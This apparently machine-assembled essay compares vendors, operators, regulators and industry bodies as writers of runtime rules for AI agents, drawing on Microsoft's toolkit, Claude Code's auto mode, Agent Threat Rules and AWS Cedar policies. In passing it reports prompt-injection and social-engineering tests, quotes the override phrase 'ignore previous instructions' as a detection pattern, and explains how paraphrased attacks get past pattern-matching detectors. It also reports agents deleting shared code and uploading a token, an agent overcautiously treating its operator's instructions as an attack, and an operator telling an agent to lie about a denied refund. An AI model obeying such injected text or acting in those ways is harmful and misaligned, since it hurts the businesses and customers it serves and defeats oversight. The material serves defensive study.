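# Who should write the runtime rules governing deployed AI agents

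## What a runtime rule is and who can write one

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, such as an email account, a customer database or a payment system, which it uses to carry out tasks one action at a time. A runtime rule determines, while the agent is working, whether a proposed action goes ahead, is blocked, or waits for a person to decide. Businesses now let agents answer customers, change bookings and pay out money, so somebody has to set limits on what they do. Four groups could write the rules. Vendors supply the models, agent platforms and security products. Operators are organisations that deploy agents for their own purposes. Regulators are public authorities that can make a rule legally binding. Industry bodies are private or non-profit organisations whose members agree on shared standards.

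### How a request becomes an action

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up orders, send email and issue refunds. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a similar support desk, where the agent may offer a small goodwill credit but the finance department must approve a larger refund.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The host, which is the ordinary program that runs the agent, sends the model one long text containing the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and a description of each tool with the fields it needs. The model outputs a structured request that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount, say $60. Because a language model only produces text, no money moves until the host reads the request and calls the payment service. The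 host then adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model, whose next output may be a request to email the customer. The loop runs until the model's output contains no tool requests.

An enforcement point is code that runs between the model's request for a tool and the host's call to it. It holds the proposed call, evaluates the rules, and lets the host run the tool only if they allow it. Developers can add one without rebuilding the agent. For example, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (2026), an open-source set of controls, attaches to hooks that common agent frameworks already expose.

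An enforcement point is of little use if the agent can bypass it, for example by writing and running its own code to call the payment service directly. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the credential for the outside service behind the enforcement point, where the agent cannot reach it.

### The rule as a function

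*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a rule as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ). Its inputs are the agent's identity A, which includes its registered purpose and owner; the path P, which lists the steps the agent has already taken; the proposed action s\*, with its arguments; and the context Σ, which no single agent's history contains, such as which other agents have read which data. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule, and the organisation sets the thresholds that turn this probability into a decision.

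Many such rules are yes-or-no tests. One of Kaptein and Khan's examples returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an action outside the organisation and no human approval appears in the path, and 0 otherwise. Their graduated example, for data leaks, returns 3/5, or 0.6, if the agent has read data of sensitivity 3 on a scale that ends at 5 and now proposes to send something outside. The organisation chooses whether 0.6 leads to a warning or a refusal. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which builds an engine of this type, and they concede that the engine's scores so far measure severity and are not calibrated probabilities.

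Ordinary access control is the narrow case in which the function uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can bar the shop's agent from the refund tool altogether, but it cannot allow one refund and forbid a second on the same order, because that decision depends on what happened earlier.

Working systems usually return a verdict instead of a number. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that hosts agents, has three verdicts: allow, deny, and ask for confirmation. Microsoft's version has four: allow, warn, deny, and escalate, which sends the action to a person.

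### The Agent Control Specification

Those four verdicts are part of the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft introduced on June 2, 2026 as a module of its toolkit. ACS is an open format for stating where in the agent's loop the rules run, what information they receive and what they can return. It defines eight interception points, and the right-hand column below applies each one to the shop.

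| Interception point | When the host asks for a verdict | A possible check at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| agent_startup | Before a session begins | Is this the approved version of the agent? |
| input | After the user's message arrives | Does the message contain a known attack? |
| pre_model_call | Before the model receives its text | Does the text include card numbers? |
| post_model_call | After the model answers | Does the answer request a tool outside the agent's job? |
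| pre_tool_call | Before a tool runs | Is the refund above the limit? |
| post_tool_call | After a tool returns its result | Does the result hold another customer's data? |
| output | Before the reply leaves | Does the reply promise a refund that no tool issued? |
| agent_shutdown | Before the session closes | Is the log complete? |

Not every product covers all eight. Guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, act on user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, according to Microsoft Community Hub's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*.

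At each interception point, the host passes ACS a record called the policy input. According to Microsoft, the record names the interception point and contains what is to be judged (for a tool call, its arguments). It also includes a snapshot of the wider situation (the user's role, earlier tool calls, any approvals), annotations from classifiers or other outside checks, and data about the tool. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so a rule about a second refund works only if the host includes the first refund in the snapshot.

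Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* gives the example of an email agent that may not write to outsiders. Its rule, a few lines long, returns "deny" if the interception point is pre_tool_call, the tool is send_email, and the recipient's address ends in one particular outside domain. The default verdict is "allow", so mail to any other outside domain would go through. That is harmless in a tutorial, but in a real company the rule's author would have to reverse the default and list the domains that count as inside, which only the company knows. Even this version would fail for the shop, since all its customers are outsiders and the agent's job is to write to them. The shop's rule has to compare the recipient's address with the one on the order.

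ACS also specifies what happens when the check itself breaks. If the manifest, the file that ties rules to interception points, refers to a field that does not exist, the verdict is "deny". An escalation with no approval system to receive it also ends in a block, according to Microsoft's reference page, *Agent Control Specification*. The page also lists a fifth verdict, "transform", which changes the action before it runs, for instance by blacking out a tracking code.

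### Why a prompt is not an enforced rule

If the shop only tells the agent in the system prompt never to refund more than $100, nothing blocks the agent's request for a $500 refund from reaching the payment service. The instruction is in the same stream of text as the customer's message and any documents the agent retrieves, and some of that text may come from an attacker. Kaptein and colleagues grant that prompts make bad paths rarer, but they conclude that prompting is not an instance of their function because it removes none of those paths.

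*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports tests of an airline agent from a public benchmark. The airline's policy exists only as text that the model is told to follow, and the cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any error message. The researchers added four gates, small programs that check a proposed change against the booking record before it takes effect. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 still proposed forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though in a single set of runs that was not repeated.

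Millstone and colleagues compared the two methods directly, with four models working on simulated Jira and ServiceNow systems (software for tracking tasks and support requests). They counted a failure when protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. With a minimal prompt, the failure rate was 63.3%. Adding six explicit rules to the prompt reduced it to 57.6%, and combining those rules with an enforced boundary reduced it to 0.2%. The rules in the prompt did cut exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the model had usually already seen the protected data.

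Enforcing the boundary reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because twelve of the 71 tasks required something that the policy denied or held for approval, and the scoring counted these as unfinished. The researchers work at Redpanda, which runs a production version of the system, and they chose tasks to which the rules applied. The results therefore show how well enforcement works when it is needed, but give little indication of how much it would hinder agents in ordinary traffic.

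Current models cope well with crude attacks. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) hid a fake system override in a customer's message, ordering a $500 travel credit. No agent issued the credit in 144 attempts, including 24 where the agent's instructions had no rule against such tricks. But when a man asked for a refund on his sister's booking as a family exception, the agents granted it in 34 of 36 attempts. Prompted agents can also be too suspicious. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent treated its own operator's instructions as a manipulation attempt and skipped the script it was supposed to follow before a refund. It still escalated the $899 refund because the amount exceeded its $500 limit.

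### Fixed logic, patterns and judgment

Some enforced rules use fixed logic to test named fields, usually in a policy language such as Rego or Cedar. The same input always gives the same answer, so an auditor can replay a decision. This works for any question that a field's value can answer. In Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, a demonstration agent for bank support had to verify authorisation before it accessed the records of sensitive customers, and each record included a risk tier. On 72 synthetic prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases, in 6% with a defensive prompt, and in none with a Rego rule that checked the risk tier. The difference between 8% and 6% is only one or two cases, which is weak evidence that the prompt helped.

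Fixed logic can make the same mistake every time. When Reddy and colleagues audited their gates, they found that 40 of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage-fee gate were legitimate, while the cancellation gate had correctly blocked all 161 of the calls it stopped. Policy languages also limit what a rule can express. Rego and Cedar can permit or forbid an action, but *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither has a built-in way to attach a duty to a permission, such as "you may read this record, and must log it within 60 seconds". Rule writers have to imitate that by chaining extra rules by hand.

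When an agent's tools do not expose structured fields, a rule must rely on pattern matching, which searches text for telltale strings. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a confidential file. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule can name those operations. If it has only a general command line, where every action is a string of text, the rule can only approximate the restriction by matching patterns in the commands. Millstone and colleagues likewise promise exact results for removing a whole field but only "best effort" for masking patterns in free text.

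A rule can't settle some questions by checking a field or matching a string. For example, some of the bank agent's customers made otherwise well-formed requests but claimed an authority they did not have. Microsoft handled these with a classifier, a model that judges the request. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a hardened prompt each stopped every improper request. The agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the hardened prompt and 27% with the classifier, the same rate as before either control was added. In ACS, the classifier's result enters the policy input as an annotation, and a fixed rule then acts on it. The outcome may still vary between runs, because the classifier may judge the same request differently each time.

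### Writing, setting, enforcing, answering

People who ask who should "make the rules" for agents often conflate four jobs that different organisations can do. One of these jobs is writing a rule, which means stating its condition precisely enough for a machine to test. Many official texts are not that precise. For example, AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, contains the control "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Joshi and colleagues observe that this doesn't specify how a system would decide, at the moment of action, whether an action is unauthorized.

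Filling in a rule's parameters requires knowledge of the business but no programming. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend a library of templates. A template might read "escalate any refund above X", and a shop's finance manager would supply X.

Enforcing a rule takes engineering, and a good rule can fail at that step. Before Microsoft's test, the bank agent had a correct, well-tested authorisation check for deposit accounts. The services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later, and their developers never connected them to the check. ACS leaves enforcement to the host, which must request a verdict and then apply it.

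Answering for a failure means bearing the blame and the cost. Millstone and colleagues note that their software enforces whatever limit the data's owner has written, while a human remains responsible for choosing the right one. In practice, that person can be hard to identify. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms in which the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, so after a disputed decision no team can reconstruct who authorised it. The shop could end up in the same position if it filled in a vendor's template with its own figure for X, a platform company enforced the rule, and a fraudster received a $5,000 refund.

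### Four authors at one refund desk

A vendor would write one rule that blocks emails to anyone except the customer on the order, and another that escalates refunds above a preset sum that the shop could change. The vendor would ship both in a rule pack, a set of ready-made rules that it updates for all its customers at once when a new kind of attack appears.

The shop, as operator, would write that the agent may refund a delivered order only once, within 30 days and for up to $100, and must send larger refunds to Finance. It would take these conditions from its returns policy and check them against its order database.

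A regulator would impose duties on every shop in its jurisdiction, such as sending refunds only to the account that paid and letting customers reach a person when the agent refuses them. It would attach penalties, and would probably leave the code and the dollar limits to the shops.

An industry body, such as an association of retailers and payment firms, would write a standard requiring every refund tool to have a limit, a second approval for refunds above that limit, and a test to confirm that the agent cannot bypass the check. Members would certify themselves or hire an auditor, and a bank or insurer could ask to see the certificate.

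The four possible rule writers differ in fit, effect, interests and liability. A vendor has seen attacks on thousands of agents but doesn't know the particular shop, where an $899 refund may be routine or may be a week's profit. A rule pack, a statute and a certificate can all exist without preventing a single bad refund. A vendor also has a product to sell, and an operator may want rules that protect it from its own customers. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator instructs the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. If $5,000 goes to a fraudster, liability determines which of the four, if any, pays it back.

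## The case for rules written by vendors

A vendor that supplies agents to many shops can spot fraud that each shop might see only once. If a fraudster gets $5,000 out of one shop's refund agent and tries the same story on another, the vendor can notice the repetition, write a rule against it and send the rule to every customer, including those nobody has attacked yet. The vendor also chooses the default settings. A small shop without security staff may never write its own rules, and would then have only the vendor's.

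Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gets this kind of overview from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on programmers' computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it submits. Users seem to read the plans but approve the requests with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three accidents from a log the company keeps: an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. These happened among Anthropic's own staff, so part of what the company knows comes from its own heavy use of the agent.

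Customers keep the defaults only when they can work with them. Claude Code used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic responded by changing the default, which no customer could have done for the others.

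### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this the starting mode for most subscription plans in August 2026 and later extended it to every plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the customer's own permission rules, which name particular tools or commands and allow them, forbid them or require a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, and sends almost everything else to the classifier.

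The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own action. It also withholds the results of the agent's tools so that hostile text on a web page does not reach the classifier directly. But if the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

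Its instructions are written in ordinary prose. One part is the same for everyone and explains how to work out what a command really does and what counts as the user's consent. The customer can edit the rest, which consists of the block rules, the exceptions and a description of the environment. At launch Anthropic sorted the block rules into four groups, shown here with examples from the current list.

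| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting shared code history (a "force push"); mass deletion in cloud storage; sending sensitive data outside |
| Degrade security | Disabling a test that guards access control; running a command with a flag that turns off a safety check |
| Cross trust boundaries | Downloading code and running it at once; using credentials that belong to the host machine and not to the task |
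| Bypass review or affect others | Merging a code change that no human approved; releasing software to live systems |

There were more than twenty rules at launch in March 2026. The documentation now lists about 45 kinds of blocked action and, for several, the version that added them. The exceptions allow ordinary work that a block rule might catch by accident, such as installing packages the project already declares or sending a password to the service it belongs to.

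The environment defines what the classifier treats as inside the organisation. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories linked to it when the session began. A company can add its other repositories, storage, internal domains and services, and name the places that need extra protection. Until it names these, the classifier relies on rough guesses, such as treating any server with "prod" in its name as a live system. Anthropic advises customers to write these entries as they would describe the company's systems to a new engineer. Claude Code ignores such entries in a project's settings files so that a downloaded project can't mark itself as trusted.

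Customers can override a good deal. The classifier applies four tiers in order:

1. "Hard deny" rules block whatever the user says. The built-in one forbids sending data out of the trusted environment.
2. "Soft deny" rules block unless something in the next two tiers overrides them.
3. "Allow" entries make exceptions to soft denials.
4. A specific request from the user lifts the soft denials that remain. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

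Even the top tier is only a default. A customer who writes a new hard-deny list without the marker "$defaults" discards Anthropic's rule. Inside a company, a developer cannot delete the administrator's entries but can add an exception that overrides an administrator's soft denial. For a firm prohibition, Anthropic points administrators to a permission rule in centrally managed settings, which takes effect before the classifier evaluates the action. Customers cannot change a few things, including when auto mode returns to asking the user, which happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

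Customers who keep the "$defaults" marker inherit each later change to the built-in lists, including changes that loosen them. The software developer Simon Willison printed the lists on launch day and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), quoted a rule that blocked any push straight to a project's default branch because that skips code review. The current documentation allows such pushes. A company that relied on the old rule to protect its main branch would have had to notice the change and add its own rule.

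Willison also objected to the method because a model's judgments can vary, and preferred a sandbox that limits files and network connections by fixed logic. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, which can run alongside the model's checks. But a sandbox restricts what a command can reach, and the accidents in Anthropic's log mostly involved things the agent had legitimate access to.

Vendor rules suit programming unusually well because a force push does the same damage in every company, so one vendor can describe it for all of them. The significance of an $899 refund, by contrast, depends on the company.

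### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit mostly supplies mechanisms. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages, including a policy engine, an identity system for agents, and a kill switch. In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, published a list of ten risks for AI agents, and Microsoft matches each risk to one or more of the toolkit's capabilities. For example, it matches "tool misuse" to a sandbox and a gateway for tool connections. Somebody still has to write the conditions under which these mechanisms act. For attack patterns, the toolkit takes many of those conditions from an outside project, Agent Threat Rules.

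Microsoft also said it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation, calling agent governance "too important to be controlled by any single vendor." On April 26, 2026, the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, proposed it to the Open Source Security Foundation as an entry-level project with six maintainers from four organisations (imran-siddique, 2026). A parallel proposal went to a second foundation. Microsoft, perhaps the vendor with the most to gain from owning the rules, thus concedes part of the argument against vendors writing them. A foundation would change who approves the toolkit's contents, but not necessarily who has the time and data to write them.

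### How one rule reaches an operator

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open collection of more than 400 rules for detecting attacks on agents. Its maintainer, Adam Lin of Taiwan, built it alone in about 55 days and paid for it from savings, according to Lin's funding appeal. A rule begins when somebody posts a description of an attack with one example. A bot turns the post into a draft, and a contributor or the maintainer writes a regular expression, a pattern that specifies what text to look for. Lin makes the final decision on what to include and publishes the collection as a free software package.

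Microsoft's toolkit then added its first 15 rules on April 13, 2026, and a batch of 287, with an automatic weekly sync, on April 26, according to the project's README, which Socket's *agent-threat-rules* reproduces. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* also reports the weekly sync, and adds that Cisco runs the pack in production and that Gen Digital, the parent of Norton and Avast, has merged a pack.

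The chain can move fast. On May 11, Microsoft's AI coding agent proposed a change to the toolkit, with four test cases that assumed ATR would detect attacks on two newly published flaws in a Microsoft product. A little over two hours later, Lin released two new rules, which caught two of the four test cases.

Updates reach operators more slowly. In May, Lin, posting as eeee2345 (2026) in *examples*, offered Microsoft a built-in command to convert ATR's files into the toolkit's format. The command turned 421 files into 1,681 rules. Siddique refused to make the core toolkit depend on an outside project and accepted the converter as a community example instead. Until then, Lin noted, operators had converted the rules by hand or kept a fixed copy of an earlier script. A weekly sync therefore keeps Microsoft's copy current, but an operator who loaded the rules in May may still be running that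 version.

The pack also has many more rules for some dangers than for others. Of the 421 rules that the README lists by category, 172 concern prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent), 105 concern manipulation of the agent, and eight concern excessive autonomy, which includes unauthorised financial actions.

### Why every rule can pass while the pack fails

ATR publishes its recall, the share of attacks that the rules catch, for each set of test texts. These are its measurements of May 23, 2026.

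| Test set | Texts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected in the wild | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| garak, all attack families | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

Garak is an open tool from the chip company NVIDIA for probing language models, and a jailbreak is a text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The 1.3% on AdvBench matters little because that set consists of plainly harmful requests, which the model itself should refuse. The zeros on PromptBench and PromptInject are more serious because those sets contain reworded attacks. According to Socket's copy of the README, pattern matching cannot close this coverage gap.

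Lin told Help Net Security that every rule had nonetheless passed its own tests. ATR requires each new rule to come with at least one text that should trigger it and one that should not, and at least five of each before the rule counts as stable. A rule against attempts to override an agent's instructions looks for the words "ignore previous instructions". It correctly flags its positive test, which contains those words, and does not flag its negative test, which asks the agent to ignore a typo in a previous message.

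Write Mᵢ for all the texts that rule i matches, and D for a set of real attacks. The pack's recall is

|D ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₙ)| / |D|

The rule's own tests show that a few texts chosen by its author lie inside Mᵢ and a few lie outside. They include no member of D. If the attacks in D use wording that no author thought of, recall is zero however many rules the pack has, even though every rule passes its own tests. Agent Threat Rules' *Research* page lists paraphrases and attacks in other languages as the expected misses. According to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the Python engine also does not analyse sequences of events, so it cannot enforce a rule against a second refund on the same order.

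False alarms are harder to judge from these figures because most of the test sets contain only attacks. ATR records the false-positive rate for those sets as zero by convention, without measuring it. In a set of 498 labelled skill files (written instructions that teach an agent a task), the rules wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones.

ATR deserves credit for publishing the zeros in its results, but those results do not always accompany the rules. The package's one-line description and Lin's funding appeal both give only one recall figure, 97.1% on garak, and an operator who finds the pack in Microsoft's toolkit may see no figure.

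### Who the author is

When a vendor ships rules it did not write, it lends its name to other people's work. A stranger may have supplied the example attack, Lin approved the pattern, Microsoft converted and distributed it, and the operator switched it on. Siddique refused the core dependency, which meant that Microsoft would host the rules without making them part of its product. An operator who installs a toolkit from Microsoft could easily miss that distinction.

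The case for vendor authorship also weakens here, because it rests on what a vendor can see across its customers, and Lin does not see the traffic of Microsoft's customers. Lin does have evidence, including a scan of 96,096 published agent skills that found 751 malicious ones, but it comes from public registries that anybody could scan. The vendor adds the ability to distribute the rules widely. That is still useful to a shop with no rules at all, provided that somebody at the vendor reads them before they go out. If nobody there reads the weekly batch, only one volunteer can stop a bad rule before it reaches the operator, and that volunteer is in effect the author. The project's own sponsorship page lists the cost of a second maintainer as $8,000 a month and describes dependence on one person as the risk that companies raise most.

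### When one update fails everywhere

A vendor that can reach all its customers within an hour can protect or disrupt all of them in that time, as two older security products show.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its attack-detection software for company computers. The update was a file of new detection patterns and contained no new program code. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to restart them in safe mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and later sued.

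CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to new patterns whose template had 21 input fields, while the Falcon software supplied only 20 values. Earlier patterns had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read it. One of the new patterns set a specific condition for that field. Falcon tried to read the missing value, and because that part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. An automatic validator had approved the file on the assumption that all 21 values would be present. CrowdStrike afterwards corrected the count, added a check that stops such reads, and hired two outside firms to review the code. It also began releasing pattern files in stages and gave customers control over when they receive them.

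Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for millions of websites, had a similar failure on July 2, 2019. It released a firewall rule meant to catch malicious scripts, and within minutes the processors handling web traffic across its network were at full load. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, and the outage lasted 27 minutes. The cause was a regular expression with two "match anything" terms in a row, followed by an equals sign. When a text of n characters contains no equals sign, the software tries about n²/2 ways of dividing the text between the two terms, then starts again from the next character. For 1,000 characters, that is about half a million attempts from the first position alone.

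Cloudflare's post-mortem lists what should have prevented this. Engineers had accidentally removed a limit on processor use a few weeks earlier. The tests checked whether a rule matched the right texts but not how long it took. Cloudflare released ordinary software in stages but firewall rules worldwide all at once, because attacks move quickly. The rule was in a trial mode that recorded matches without blocking anything, but the servers still had to run it. Cloudflare restored the limit, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules, added speed tests and moved to staged releases, with an exception for emergencies.

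Agent rules can fail the same way. ATR's patterns are also regular expressions, and several vendors use the same ones. The damage would probably be milder, because a broken rule stops an agent but leaves the computer running. When Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and a programmer can switch to approving actions by hand. A shop whose agent answers customers overnight may have nobody available to approve them.

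Vendors reply that they can release rules in stages and let customers choose the timing. Staging does limit the damage from a crash. Had CrowdStrike sent its file first to 1% of the machines that eventually failed, about 85,000 would have gone down, and the company could have stopped there. But staging also sacrifices some of the speed that makes vendor rules attractive, since the last customers to receive a rule stay exposed the longest. Vendors therefore keep a faster route for emergencies, and a faulty rule sent that way can still cause a widespread outage. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare was rushing out protection against a new flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It released one change gradually and a related one through a system that reached its whole network within seconds. The second change caused about 25 minutes of errors for customers who account for some 28%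 of its web traffic.

Control over the timing of updates helps only if it covers the update that causes the failure. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could keep the Falcon program a version or two behind, but the setting did not apply to pattern files. Claude Code's block rules change with numbered releases, so a company can delay new rules by delaying an upgrade, or freeze them by copying the lists into its own settings without "$defaults". If it freezes them, it gets no new protection until somebody updates the copy. For Gen Digital, eeee2345 proposed a compromise, a weekly sync that is off by default and only produces drafts for a person to approve. That person needs the time and knowledge to judge several hundred patterns, which is the work the operator hoped to leave to the vendor.

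Staging also catches only the failures that somebody notices. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare noticed their failures within minutes because machines crashed and websites went down. A rule that becomes too permissive causes no such visible failure. If Anthropic had first tried its looser rule on default branches with a small group, the group would have reported fewer interruptions. But the change's safety depended on what each company's default branch was connected to, and at some companies a push to that branch goes straight to the live product.

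## The case for rules written by operators

Operators know many things about their own businesses that Anthropic cannot see, such as what happens when somebody pushes code to a company's main branch. The online shop knows which refunds are routine, which of its files contain card details, and that the finance manager approves large refunds except in August, when a deputy does. None of this appears in a vendor's data about attacks, and some of it changes from month to month.

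The shop also has the authority to act on what it knows. It issued the agent's login for the payment service and can restrict or cancel that login immediately. But it can write rules only where the agent's developer allows them. To remedy developers' one-size-fits-all settings, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that regulators require agents to accept rules from their users.

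The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning. He argued that an economy depends largely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers will sail half empty. A planning board works from statistics, which leave out such details, so he concluded that decisions should go to the people who know the circumstances. Those people also need to know how their decisions fit into the wider economy, which he thought they could learn from prices. A shop that sets refund limits has no similar signal that a fraudster has just robbed another shop. Hayek's argument therefore supports letting the shop write its own limits and approvals, but not its own rules against attack patterns.

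### From a sentence to a Cedar policy

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, a product from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lets operators write and enforce such rules. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the operator's policies. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a company's security, compliance and operations teams can set limits without changing the agent's code.

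The shop's returns policy lets the agent refund up to $100. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, the advice is to state who may act, which tool they may use, and under what condition. AWS marks "when the amount is reasonable" as vague and "less than $10,000" as precise. Only the operator can replace the first with the second, because what counts as reasonable depends on the business. In Cedar, the shop's rule would look like this:

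```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"the-shops-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the refund tool, and the resource is the shop's gateway. The condition checks the amount in the agent's request. The gateway denies any request that no policy permits, so the shop doesn't need a separate rule against a $500 refund. A policy that begins with "forbid" overrides any permission. This version accepts any principal, so a shop with several agents would also name the one that may issue refunds.

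AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* builds the same policy with a $1,000 limit. The operator can write the Cedar code by hand or type "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars" and have an AI tool produce it. Somebody still has to check the details. A refund of exactly $100 is allowed if the rule is "up to $100" (<=) but not if it is "under $100" (<). The units must also match, because if the shop's payment tool counts in cents, the $100 policy above caps refunds at one dollar.

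The operator then attaches the policy to the gateway and deploys it, which takes two or three minutes. AWS's tutorial tests its $1,000 limit with a $500 refund, which the gateway allows, and a $2,000 refund, which it denies. The shop would do better to test $100 and $101, since a mix-up between < and <= shows up only at the limit.

A policy can pass such tests and still block ordinary business. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how a gateway can evaluate a new policy on live requests without enforcing it, and count the decisions the policy would have changed. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the policy will not block current traffic. But zero can also mean that the policy does nothing. If the author wants to forbid refunds above $100 but enters 10,000, thinking in cents, when the tool uses dollars, the count will stay at zero. If the count is above zero,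 somebody at the shop has to look at the affected refunds and decide whether the policy was right.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The policy above denies a $500 refund but does not send it to Finance. An approval rule has to check whether somebody has approved the refund, but plain Cedar evaluates one request at a time. In August 2026 AWS introduced Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can check what the agent did earlier in the session. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, existing Cedar policies still work in Dogwood.

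AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank whose written rules require a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. The Dogwood version forbids such a refund unless a supervisor has approved the same charge within the last 30 minutes, so the agent cannot use one refund's approval for another. The shop could do the same by permitting refunds in general, forbidding those above $100 without approval, and giving the agent a tool for asking Finance.

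Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions can go wrong in more ways. InfoQ (2026) describes a cap on transfers that counts only completed ones. If an agent submits three $2,000 transfers at once, the cap fails because none has completed when the gateway checks.

Dogwood also tracks only the current session. The shop allows one refund per order, but a customer who returns the next day starts a new session, and the gateway no longer counts the first refund. Rewording the policy can't fix this, so the shop would have to build the check into the refund tool, which can look up the order in the database.

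### Templates for people who do not program

A compliance officer may know every approval rule in a company and still be unable to write them in Dogwood. Kaptein and colleagues propose a template library that would give that officer four common kinds of rule to choose from. The right-hand column applies each kind to the shop.

| Template | What the officer fills in | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Which actions need approval, and for which agents | Refunds above $100 |
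| Data sensitivity | The level at which outside messages need a check | Any email after the agent has opened card details |
| Information barrier | Which kinds of data must stay apart | Supplier prices and customer chats |
| Execution bound | The maximum number of steps | 40 steps per request |

Choosing sensible values is harder than filling in the form, because rules interact. The engine in Kaptein and colleagues' framework combines the probabilities that its rules return, π₁ to πₙ, into one score:

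v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Three rules that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If the shop pauses any action that scores above 0.4, it will pause an action with this score, although no single rule would have triggered the pause. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running a new rule in flag-only mode and testing it on a representative sample of past runs before enforcing it.

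They have not tested whether compliance officers can use such a library. Someone who can program would also have to write and maintain the templates, and the officer could ask only for what the library contains. For example, the shop's once-per-order rule fits none of the four templates.

### Translating written policies automatically

Many operators have neither the staff nor the time for this. The shop may have one person who looks after the website, and a hospital may have a long written policy that nobody has turned into code. Users of Claude Code do write their own rules, but the rules Anthropic counted allow commands to run without approval. If a language model could translate the documents operators already have, the objection would be much weaker.

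Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tried this with two of their employer's internal systems, one for human resources and one for security operations. A model extracts sentences that state a rule from the design documents and sorts them into permitted and forbidden inputs and outputs. A second model checks the sorting. The pipeline then combines the rules with examples from the documents to make a prompt for a classifier, which judges each message to and from the agent. A security engineer reviews the prompt before it takes effect and can approve it, reject it or ask for changes.

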